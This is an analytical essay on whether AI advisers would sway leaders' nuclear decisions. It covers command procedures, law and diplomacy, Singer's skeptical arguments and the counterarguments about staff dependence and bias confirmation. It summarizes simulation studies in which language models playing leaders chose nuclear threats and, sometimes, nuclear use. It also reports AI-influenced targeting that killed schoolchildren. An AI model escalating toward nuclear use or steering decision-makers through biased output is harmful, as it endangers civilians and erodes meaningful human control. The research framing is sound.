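# Would AI advisers carry weight in a real nuclear crisis? The skeptical case and the replies to it

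## How nuclear decisions are made and where an AI adviser could enter

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which the leader of a nuclear-armed state might order the use of nuclear weapons, or fears that an adversary is about to. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known case. Leaders in such a crisis draw on the work of intelligence agencies, commanders, diplomats and personal confidants, and governments have begun to use artificial intelligence in that work. An AI adviser is an AI system that produces assessments, forecasts, options or recommendations for a leader or their staff but has no power to act on them.

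Scholars and officials disagree about how much such a system would matter, and they start from different assumptions about how a leader reaches a nuclear decision. Skeptics expect it to matter very little. They argue that leaders rely on long-held beliefs, trust in particular people and direct contact with the other side, and that large bureaucracies dilute the influence of any one source of advice. Their opponents answer that officials increasingly depend on AI, that its output reaches leaders inside staff papers and intelligence reports, and that a leader with minutes to decide cannot check much of it.

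### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service, he may ask his military leaders for advice, but he does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule him. The National Security Council made this "sole authority" official policy in 1948 (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*), and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

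Russia's published doctrine likewise reserves the decision to the president. In China, official defense papers place the nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and outsiders do not know how much say the other members would have. The United States has published far more about its procedures than either country, so most of what outsiders know in detail about the steps before an order describes the American system and may not apply to Russia or China.

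### What comes before the order

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes a nuclear launch order as the intended culmination of a process that runs through many interdependent systems. US doctrine divides the work into five functions. Force management keeps weapons and crews ready, planning produces and revises the war plans, and situation monitoring gathers and assesses information on forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers review and consultation over whether to use the weapons, and force direction carries out what the president decides. An AI system could contribute to any of these functions without being asked whether to launch.

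Planning begins years before a crisis, and other people write the options long before the president sees them. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions. Military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. As Knight-Boyle describes it, the result is a set of strike options in the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in the briefcase known as the football. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, planners cut it down to a list that a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can reject all of these options and, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces,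 to draft a new one.

Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch and send the data through ground stations to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, where teams judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. Unless the attack looks massive, they would bring in more senior officials step by step and check the warning against other intelligence before bringing in the president. Ground radars can pick up the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, by which time the president may already be in an emergency conference with his advisers. If he wants to discuss strikes, the officer in charge at the Pentagon's command center convenes a formal decision conference. Knight-Boyle notes that some advisers may be out of reach, and nothing obliges the president to consult the others or to listen to them.

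That sequence applies to one kind of emergency. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, separates scenarios in which the military wakes up the president from scenarios in which the president wakes up the military. In the first kind, the president has minutes to respond to a missile warning (under ten, by some estimates) and may have to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. But a nuclear crisis might also grow out of a conventional war in Europe or a president's wish to use the weapons first, and then leaders may have days or weeks. The Congressional Research Service points out that even under attack the president could wait, because bombers can leave their bases early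 and missiles on submarines might survive.

Much of the disagreement about AI advisers probably comes from people imagining different emergencies. Leaders can consult old friends, send envoys and argue with their cabinets when they have days to decide, while the worry that nobody could check a machine's output applies mostly when they have minutes. The time available also changes where AI could have an effect. In a two-week crisis, analysts write new reports, staff draft new papers, and a president could put a question to a chatbot on any evening. In a ten-minute warning, hardly anyone drafts anything, so any effect AI had would come through the sensor software or the war plans, which people would have largely settled beforehand.

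### Where an AI adviser could enter

An AI adviser can affect nuclear use only through a person who reads or hears its output. In automated launch, by contrast, a machine gives or carries out the order without a human decision. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" designed to send a launch order even if a first strike had killed the leadership, though most accounts say that it too had a human crew. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) draws a similar distinction. She writes that military AI today mostly supports decisions rather than making them, but she worries that people facing large amounts of data may lack the time to assess its recommendations.

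The officials who shaped US policy made the same distinction. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two of them, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in 2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decision-making. He is impatient with people who turn this into "no AI in NC3", the nuclear command, control and communications network that links sensors, leaders and forces. McGuire expects AI throughout that network and wants to reserve only the decision to use the weapons for the president. On his view, then, the policy permits an AI adviser, and its advocates expected something like one.

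The output of such a system could enter at four places, and the furthest from the leader is the warning data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for tools that combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Agahi cautions that a system may detect a launch well and still lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat. People also stand between this data and the leader. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system was not an AI in the modern sense,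 but the episode shows how someone who doubts a machine's warning can keep it from reaching the leader.

Intelligence reports are another way in. An analyst may use a language model to translate intercepts or summarize cables, and the report then goes up under the agency's name. Shanahan thinks leaders may be unaware that AI has shaped their picture of events, and he would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the drafting of nuclear options. He saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he called its use in neighboring systems all but certain. (The first half of that sits a little awkwardly with testimony he quotes in the same article: the head of Strategic Command had told senators in March that his command would use AI to "enable and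 accelerate decision-making".)

Staff papers are closer to the leader. In these memos, aides set out options, forecast how the adversary will react to each, and may recommend one. An aide who asks a model for options and forecasts will keep some and drop others, and the leader sees only the finished memo. Finally, an AI could enter through conversation, when the leader questions it directly or an aide does so in the room and reads out the answer.

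An AI's influence is direct if the leader knows that the advice comes from an AI. It is upstream if AI-assisted warning, intelligence, summaries or option papers reach him as the work of people or agencies. The distinction depends only on what the leader knows. If a general introduces a missile assessment as "the AI's estimate", any influence it has is direct. If an aide copies a memo from a chatbot and signs it, any influence it has is upstream, even if he does this just before the meeting. The skeptics' claim that leaders would not consult a machine, even if true, therefore applies only to direct influence. For upstream influence, they must rely on their separate argument about bureaucracy.

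### What it means for advice to carry weight

An adviser's weight is how much its input changes the leader's decision from what it would otherwise have been. Suppose a president privately settles on a naval blockade on Monday. On Tuesday he reads an AI's paper recommending a blockade and praises it to his cabinet. The paper carried no weight, since he would have ordered the blockade anyway. But suppose also that the aide who wrote Monday's briefing had asked a model to cut five options to three, and that one of the two it dropped was a private offer to the adversary, which the president would have preferred. The model's output then changed the decision, even though nobody in the room mentioned the model.

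Here, "without it" usually means that a human analyst would have written the summary instead. If the analyst would have written much the same thing, the AI carried little weight, however heavily the president relied on the summary. The AI's weight lies in the differences between the two versions, such as an omitted source or a "probably" that became "very likely". Counting the briefings that contain AI-assisted text therefore can't settle how much weight the AI carries. The count measures exposure, which upstream influence requires, but AI-assisted text can appear in many briefings and still carry little weight.

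Advice can also influence a leader who does not defer to it. A leader defers when he follows advice against his own judgment. A president might have no view on whether the other side's troop movements are an exercise, read an estimate that they are, and plan accordingly. He would not have deferred to anybody, but the estimate may have carried great weight. Evidence that leaders would refuse to let a machine overrule them does not rule out this kind of influence.

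A human adviser may have carried weight with President Harry Truman without Truman noticing. On April 25, 1945, two weeks into his presidency, Truman read a memo on the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project. Groves opened by claiming that the bomb should be "a decisive factor in winning the present war more quickly", and later wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". He did not offer Truman a choice about whether to use the bomb. Knight-Boyle argues that the memo framed Truman's understanding from the start, and she sides with historians who think he inherited the decision more than he made it. Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision had been his.

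Both could be sincere, so a leader's own account is weak evidence of how much weight advice carried. The memo is weak evidence too, because Truman also inherited a finished weapons program, a trained bomber group and a war, and he might have made the same decision after reading a neutral memo. In that case, the project's momentum influenced him far more than Groves's wording did. Nobody can rerun April 1945 with a different memo. Experiments can give an input to some participants and withhold it from others, but those participants are not presidents in a crisis.

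### What the law and the diplomacy cover

The US statute and the US-Chinese statement that deal most directly with AI and nuclear weapons concern human control of the decision to use those weapons, and neither restricts AI advice.

The statute is Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in full in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In the first of the section's two parts, Congress gives its opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, provided that it does not expose critical weapons to compromise. The second part declares it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle protects the step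 after the president has decided, but the section does not regulate what informs his decision. In the first part, Congress even welcomes AI in early warning and planning, two of the stages where an adviser could enter.

Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to a meeting in Lima in November 2024, at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan and Messmer both call this an agreement. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council and is the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, would not, because the two governments put the same sentence into separate accounts of the meeting. He still counts that as a win by the standards of US-Chinese arms control. The sentence was also narrower than the Biden administration's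 promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person involved in every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the work of an AI adviser, but a human analyst who reads and forwards an AI's assessment would seem to satisfy the promise.

The diplomacy has since broadened, but it is no closer to covering AI advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI before a September 2026 summit in Washington, and that Xi called at the summit for AI to stay under human control. The two met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times'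 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would cover far more than nuclear weapons. The Chinese version is vaguer. In the Xinhua wording carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

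The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the nuclear provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, lists none on AI, though it does not claim to be exhaustive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 act would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which would have extended the restrictions to the planning stage, but the committee's draft does not include it. The House passed its own version of the act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's that month in protest at the war with Iran, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*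 recounts. The act was still unsettled in November, when Senator Tim Kaine predicted in Defense Daily's *Kaine* that Congress would settle it at the same time as the defense spending bill.

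## The skeptical case: leaders would neither consult an AI nor defer to it

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the skeptical view. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America whose books appear on US military reading lists, published the essay in June 2026, a few months after a study of language models in simulated crises led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. His central claim is that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, now or in the future. He also makes a stronger claim about the scenarios that worry researchers, which require a leader who either handed the decision to an AI beforehand or "consults an AI for advice" when weighing a strike. He thinks either would be "the most unlikely of political outcomes".

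Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that leaders will keep the launch decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of it. The claim that bears on AI advisers is that leaders would not even consult an AI, and Singer argues for it much less fully.

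### Singer's premises

Singer thinks the use of nuclear weapons will always come down to politics and war, even though AI may improve and governments may change or ignore their laws. Politicians keep such decisions for themselves because they trust their own judgment. He doubts that an elected leader would defer to an AI even over a Supreme Court nomination, let alone a nuclear launch. He thinks Biden and Xi found it so easy to agree on human control in 2024 because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

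Elected leaders also have voters to fear. Singer expects a public outcry at any proposal to put AI in charge of nuclear decisions, and he thinks a leader who even contemplated rebuilding the command system for that purpose would lose office. He cites a figure of only 3 percent of Americans who believe that people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders have less to fear from voters, but Singer expects them to guard their authority even more closely. His example is China's "Chairman Responsibility System", under which, he says, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. (Other outsiders are less sure how much say the commission's other members have.)

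Singer argues that the armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear war. They adopt it to save money, time or staff, or to get better at things they do badly, and fast conventional targeting is the clearest case. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, and each side then had to work out whether it had destroyed its target or needed to try again. AI can speed up every step of that cycle. Nuclear targets, by contrast, are large, planners usually choose them in advance, and nobody expects to spend weeks striking them in short cycles.

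He also objects on technical grounds that developers have no data from nuclear wars to train a model on, and that an adversary could try to mislead the model by manipulating the information it receives. An AI would have to withstand such manipulation extremely well before anyone could trust it with a launch decision, and developers have found that very hard to achieve.

### The Chinese procurement requests

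As evidence of what militaries want, Singer cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. He says projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". His description matches the collection examined in *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That collection covers requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024.

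The lack of nuclear projects in such a collection is weak evidence. The army published these requests to attract bids from companies, especially ones that had not worked with it before, and the collection contains no classified documents. Many of the requests involved small sums, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. China buys major weapons, so it must buy them through other routes, and it would probably buy software for nuclear command the same way.

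The collection also contains some evidence against Singer's broader conclusion. Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI to support strategic decisions, including tools to predict political tensions and social unrest from news, social media and business data. At least one request was for AI to help commanders plan their response to "major international and domestic events". The researchers report that the Chinese military sees such systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, and they worry that relying on AI to interpret world events could complicate crisis management. None of this involves launching nuclear weapons, but an AI adviser would be expected to forecast how a foreign crisis will develop, and such a forecast could reach Chinese leaders in a nuclear crisis as easily as in any other.

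### Priors, trusted people and friction

A skeptic can also make three arguments that Singer does not discuss and that bear more directly on how much weight an AI adviser would carry.

One skeptical argument is that a leader's priors, the beliefs about the adversary and the use of force that he held before the crisis, would outweigh an AI's advice. A president who has believed for twenty years that the other side respects only strength will probably dismiss an AI's forecast that it would accept a compromise, and a forecast of aggression would only confirm what he already believes. Neither forecast would change his decision. If priors are that strong, it hardly matters whether he knows that a machine produced the forecast, so the argument applies to upstream as well as direct influence.

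Skeptics also point to personal trust and direct channels. A leader may listen to an old friend or a relative because of a shared history that no AI has with him. He may also talk to the adversary through a hotline or a private envoy and learn in one conversation what his analysts could only guess at. He could then decide with little regard for his briefing papers, including anything an AI had contributed to them.

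Finally, skeptics point to bureaucratic friction, meaning the delay, filtering, rivalry and checking that advice meets on its way to a leader. An AI's estimate might enter a draft that a rival agency disputes, a committee softens and a chief of staff cuts to one line. This is the skeptics' main answer to the argument that an AI could influence a decision upstream, through the material staff prepare for the leader.

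### A milder version

A skeptic could also accept that leaders will consult AI but expect them to grow more careful as the stakes rise. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, raises this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He notes that the added risks from AI might make officials more cautious in choosing between algorithms and people for tasks such as early warning. He argues that militaries want their systems to work and want full control over their most destructive weapons.

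Horowitz does not commit to that outcome, though. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, especially after accidents, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He calls the middle stage a "trust gap" and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. On this view, the skeptics could be right for some years and wrong before and after. Horowitz also says there is only "nascent evidence, at best" about how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems, which should make both camps less confident.

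### The simulations that skeptics object to

The study behind the headlines was Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

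At least one side made some kind of nuclear signal in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. It is harder to tell how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but he counts any action that scores 450 or more on his scale. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, while threats to destroy the enemy's cities score 850 or 950, so the count may include games in which a model made an extreme threat without using a nuclear weapon. He mentions three cases that seem to be strategic threats made before either side had used one.

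A model's move reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by randomly replacing some nuclear-level moves with more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the rule turned both into strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 scored 450 or more in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

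Some of this aggression probably came from the design of the game. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities earned less territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario the models read that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and in another that defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

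The larger problem is that no human leader receives AI advice in Payne's game. The models play the leaders, so the study cannot show how far a model's output would change a person's decision. A model told to play a risk-loving premier may also behave quite differently from one that an aide asks for a list of options. Payne says that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". He wants to know how the models reason because he expects them to help with tasks such as assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. Singer's objection is therefore fairer as a criticism of the headlines than of the study. He concedes too much even to the headlines when he accepts as accurate the claim that the models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", since no humans played the game.

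In their August 2026 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a state in 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the state and the wording and put every question to each model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. These models look far more restrained than Payne's, but the figures are not directly comparable because Payne counted whole games. The two sides made about thirty moves in an average game, so a choice that was rare on any one turn could still appear in many games.

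The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, so an aide who asked twice could get very different recommendations. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so they cannot say whether the models are more hawkish than the people they might assist. They also did not have anyone read a recommendation and then make a decision.

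Both studies are about the advice that models might give, so a skeptic can accept every number in them and still expect leaders to ignore that advice. But the studies don't support the skeptics either. Jensen and colleagues point out that even if humans make every decision, language models "may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers", and Singer does not answer this point.

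### From "no deference" to "no influence"

Singer says that leaders are most unlikely to consult an AI, but he defends this by arguing that they would not hand the decision to a machine or "blindly follow its advice" when they disagreed with it. A president could ask an AI for its opinion every hour and still do neither. An unnamed reader makes much the same objection in a comment below Singer's essay. The reader imagines an adviser with more knowledge than any human and an uncanny ability to predict events, and asks whether the person with a finger on the button would really refuse to consult it, "even as one advisor among many".

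Self-confidence does not rule out consulting an AI. If it stopped leaders from consulting machines, it should also stop them from consulting people, yet presidents have rarely lacked confidence and have still kept large staffs of advisers. Singer's comparison with the Supreme Court helps his opponents. A president won't let his aides choose the nominee, but the aides who draw up the shortlist can have a lot of influence over who gets the seat. Leaders could also consult an AI even though using nuclear weapons is a political decision, because politicians take advice on political decisions all the time.

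The argument from voters is stronger. A president might well refuse to appoint an official AI adviser, or to be seen with one, for fear of how voters would react. But voters cannot punish a president for uses of AI they don't know about, such as a private question to a chatbot or an AI-written paragraph in an intelligence report. The 3 percent figure is weak evidence, since people who stop short of trusting AI almost all of the time may still be willing to trust it some of the time.

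Horowitz gives a reason to expect the opposite of what Singer predicts about authoritarian leaders. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and officials, and he thinks they might adopt algorithms to depend less on these people and to centralize control over nuclear use. He is mainly discussing automation, but similar reasoning could apply to advice. A ruler who suspects his generals of plotting against him may prefer advice from a system with no career ambitions, although he would still have to trust the people who built and run it.

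Singer's point about what militaries need is also partly right. Nuclear planners may have little use for AI that tracks moving targets. But a leader in a crisis also needs intelligence, forecasts and options, and the Chinese requests suggest that at least one nuclear power wants AI for some of that work. The head of US Strategic Command has also said that he wants AI to speed up decisions.

The lack of data on nuclear war is a good reason to distrust an AI's opinion on whether to launch, but a weaker reason to expect leaders to ignore that opinion, since bad advice can influence them too. A model also does not need such data to translate an intercept or summarize a cable, and human advisers have never been through a nuclear exchange either.

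Singer's premises therefore make a strong case that leaders will make the decision themselves and a reasonable case that they will avoid being seen to rely on AI. They give much less reason to doubt that AI would influence the advice leaders receive, because most of the premises concern a leader who knows he is dealing with a machine.

Singer himself describes several ways AI could mislead leaders. He says AI-generated fakes have already fooled heads of state, including some who lead nuclear powers. He warns that militaries are adopting civilian language models, which can invent facts and reproduce biases, and that overconfident people may misjudge both their own side's AI and the enemy's. He also expects an AI arms race to make states feel less secure and AI-enabled hypersonic weapons to give leaders less time. Most of these risks, such as fake videos, do not involve an AI adviser. But a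 military language model that writes a summary is acting as an adviser, and if a false summary leads a president to misread the enemy, the model has influenced his decision even though no one deferred to it. Singer wants political and military leaders to learn more about AI's realities, which makes more sense if AI could mislead them in this way than if, as he claims, they would never consult it.

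## The opposing case: dependence on AI and influence through staff

Opponents of the skeptical view can accept most of Singer's premises. They expect the officials who inform a president to rely on AI for so much ordinary work that, when a crisis begins, those officials cannot do the work in time without it. Some opponents add that AI can influence a leader by strengthening beliefs he already holds, in which case strong priors would not protect him from it.

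### How dependence could build up

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described where such dependence might end when he spoke in Washington in 2025. He worried about a scenario in which "the models accidentally take over the world" as people in authority, perhaps including a US president, come to rely on a future ChatGPT so heavily that they cannot make decisions without it. Alex de Waal, a conflict researcher at Tufts University, recounts the remark in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* Altman was speculating about a version that did not exist, and his company sells ChatGPT, so he has some interest in people thinking that it could become indispensable.

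Some specialists in nuclear deterrence have a more extreme fear. Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports that they see a "slippery slope" toward leaders who rely on AI's guidance so much that they would launch if it told them to. That would be deference, and Singer has good arguments against it, but the dependence argument doesn't require it.

In a hypothetical ten-person office, analysts write a nightly summary of a rival's missile movements. A language model can draft the summary in minutes, so the office starts using one and the analysts turn to other work. Over the next few years some of them leave, and their managers don't replace them because the summary still comes out on time. New analysts learn to check the model's drafts but not to write a summary from the raw reports. Other offices get used to the format and build their own papers around it. By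 now analysts have to explain themselves if they reject a draft, but not if they pass it on. Then a crisis starts, and the White House wants a summary every three hours. Only two people in the office can still write one without the model, and they can't keep up.

The model in this example has gained influence because staff now depend on it, even if its drafts are no better than before. In the first month, an analyst could have written much the same summary without it, but a few years later, the president would get the summary late or not at all if the model were unavailable. Nobody involved thinks the model is wiser than they are, and the president may not know it exists.

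The evidence is much better for the start of this process than for the rest. LawAI, a research organization, reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes video with AI, can do what once required 2,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools had cut the time for some tasks in the war with Iran from hours or days to seconds. But neither figure shows what happened to the people who used to do the work. If they moved to another office and kept their skills, an agency could call them back in a crisis.

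It is also unclear whether people will eventually have to justify ignoring AI. Officials plausibly have an incentive to follow it, since one who overrules a machine's warning and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with. But embarrassing failures could create the opposite incentive. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report about a Chinese ship, and an analyst who read it might feel safer working without a chatbot.

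Agencies could prevent the final stage, for instance by having analysts write one summary a week without the model. That would work less well for tasks such as sorting satellite images or translating thousands of intercepts, because no agency could keep enough people in reserve to do them by hand. Dependence therefore seems most likely in high-volume work at the bottom of the intelligence system, and least likely for judgments that a president can get by asking a general.

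### What governments had adopted by late 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration called for the "aggressive" use of AI in the Defense Department, and that December the department introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees AI tools. Both dates come from Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of a Foreign Affairs article by Erin Dumbacher. The launch is weak evidence of dependence on AI, because employees may ignore the platform or use it only to edit emails.

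The department followed with an AI strategy in January 2026 that aims to build a military organized around AI. Under its "Agent Network" project, it plans to develop AI systems that support battle management and decision-making, from planning operations to carrying out strikes. Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی برای فرضیات*, an article from an Iranian outlet hostile to the US military, describes the project but concedes that a strategy does not prove that such systems are working. It also cites an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February. Officials can adopt AI faster than they hire people to check it, and the dependence argument assumes something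 like that.

Military use of AI is much better documented in the war with Iran. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that planners in most parts of the US military had come to use Anthropic's language model Claude, together with Maven, every day. Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Eva-Nour Repussard, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, replies that the important issue is whether human involvement is meaningful or only nominal.

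She may have in mind cases like the strike on February 28, the first day of the war, when US forces hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Bloomberg reported in September that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and "an overreliance on AI" had all played a role, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Some personnel had reportedly relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System to select targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

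If Bloomberg is right, people kept the authority to strike and AI still influenced what they struck, which is the pattern the opponents expect in a nuclear crisis. But it's hard to say how much the AI affected the choice, because old images can also mislead people who use no software, and the same staff might have chosen the same building from a paper map.

Evidence of AI use is thinner closer to nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command was only describing a plan when he spoke of speeding up decisions with AI. AI use in other nuclear-armed states is even harder to assess. China's army has asked companies to bid on forecasting software, but that doesn't show it has a working system. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton, says that major powers already use AI in war games. According to Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*,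 he thinks it is uncertain how far they have brought it into real military decisions.

Some heads of government consult chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged in 2025 that he used them for second opinions, and Swedish critics objected. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said before he took office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis. Once he was in office, critics said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine their independence. He replied on X that he had checked with Google's Gemini. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes the outcry that followed.

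Neither country has nuclear weapons, although South Korea would be deeply involved in any nuclear crisis with North Korea. At least outside a crisis, the two cases count against Singer's claim that leaders are most unlikely to consult an AI. They also support his point about voters, since both men drew criticism for using AI and a more cautious leader might have kept quiet. But Gemini probably carried no weight with Lee, who seems to have used it to defend a decision he had already made.

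Other writers expect much closer involvement. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) cites a 2018 RAND Corporation study that reasoned an AI could be acting as an adviser by 2040. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) thinks an AI model centered on the Oval Office could reshape how presidents make decisions and keep records. These are forecasts, and Lee's and Kristersson's habits are better evidence that politicians will use AI when it is convenient.

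### How AI could strengthen a leader's priors

Skeptics argue that a leader's long-held beliefs would outweigh an AI's advice. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, argues in an essay for Time (2026) that AI can present leaders' own assumptions back to them as objective analysis, which is a reason to doubt that the beliefs and the advice would compete. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an unsigned summary of what appears to be the same essay, explains the reasoning in more detail.

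People built the models and produced their training data, so the models contain human biases from the start. Users then add their own, because what they believe affects what they ask. Presidents and their advisers already have to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence in light of what one already thinks. They also tend to notice vivid facts and overlook dull ones. When an AI repeats a reader's biases in fluent, confident prose, the reader may mistake the answer for an independent check.

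The Young Journalists Club repeats an example from Andrew Moore, Central Command's first adviser on AI. A soldier suspects that a house in a civilian area has a military use and that a black pickup truck parked nearby is connected to it. He asks an AI to find evidence for this. Within seconds it returns 15,000 apparent confirmations, but the house may still be the wrong target. The AI need not have invented anything, because the soldier asked only for supporting evidence. Many of the 15,000 items could also come from the same original report.

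Something similar could happen to a president who believes that the other side respects only strength. He might ask his staff what signs there are of an attack. An aide puts the question to a model in those words and gets a long list of troop movements, angry speeches and canceled leave. The president sees only this list, which fits his view, though the model might have produced one just as long if the aide had asked for signs that the adversary wanted a way out.

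The skeptics can answer that advice which agrees with the president changes nothing, and that is true if he has already decided what to do. But a president who believes that an enemy is aggressive may still hesitate for days over how to respond, and a paper that makes him surer could end the hesitation. It could also lead him to dismiss an adviser who doubts the threat, or to act without waiting two more days for a reply. AI can therefore carry weight even when it agrees with a president's strong priors, though Yarhi-Milo's argument does not establish how often strong priors lead to AI influence.

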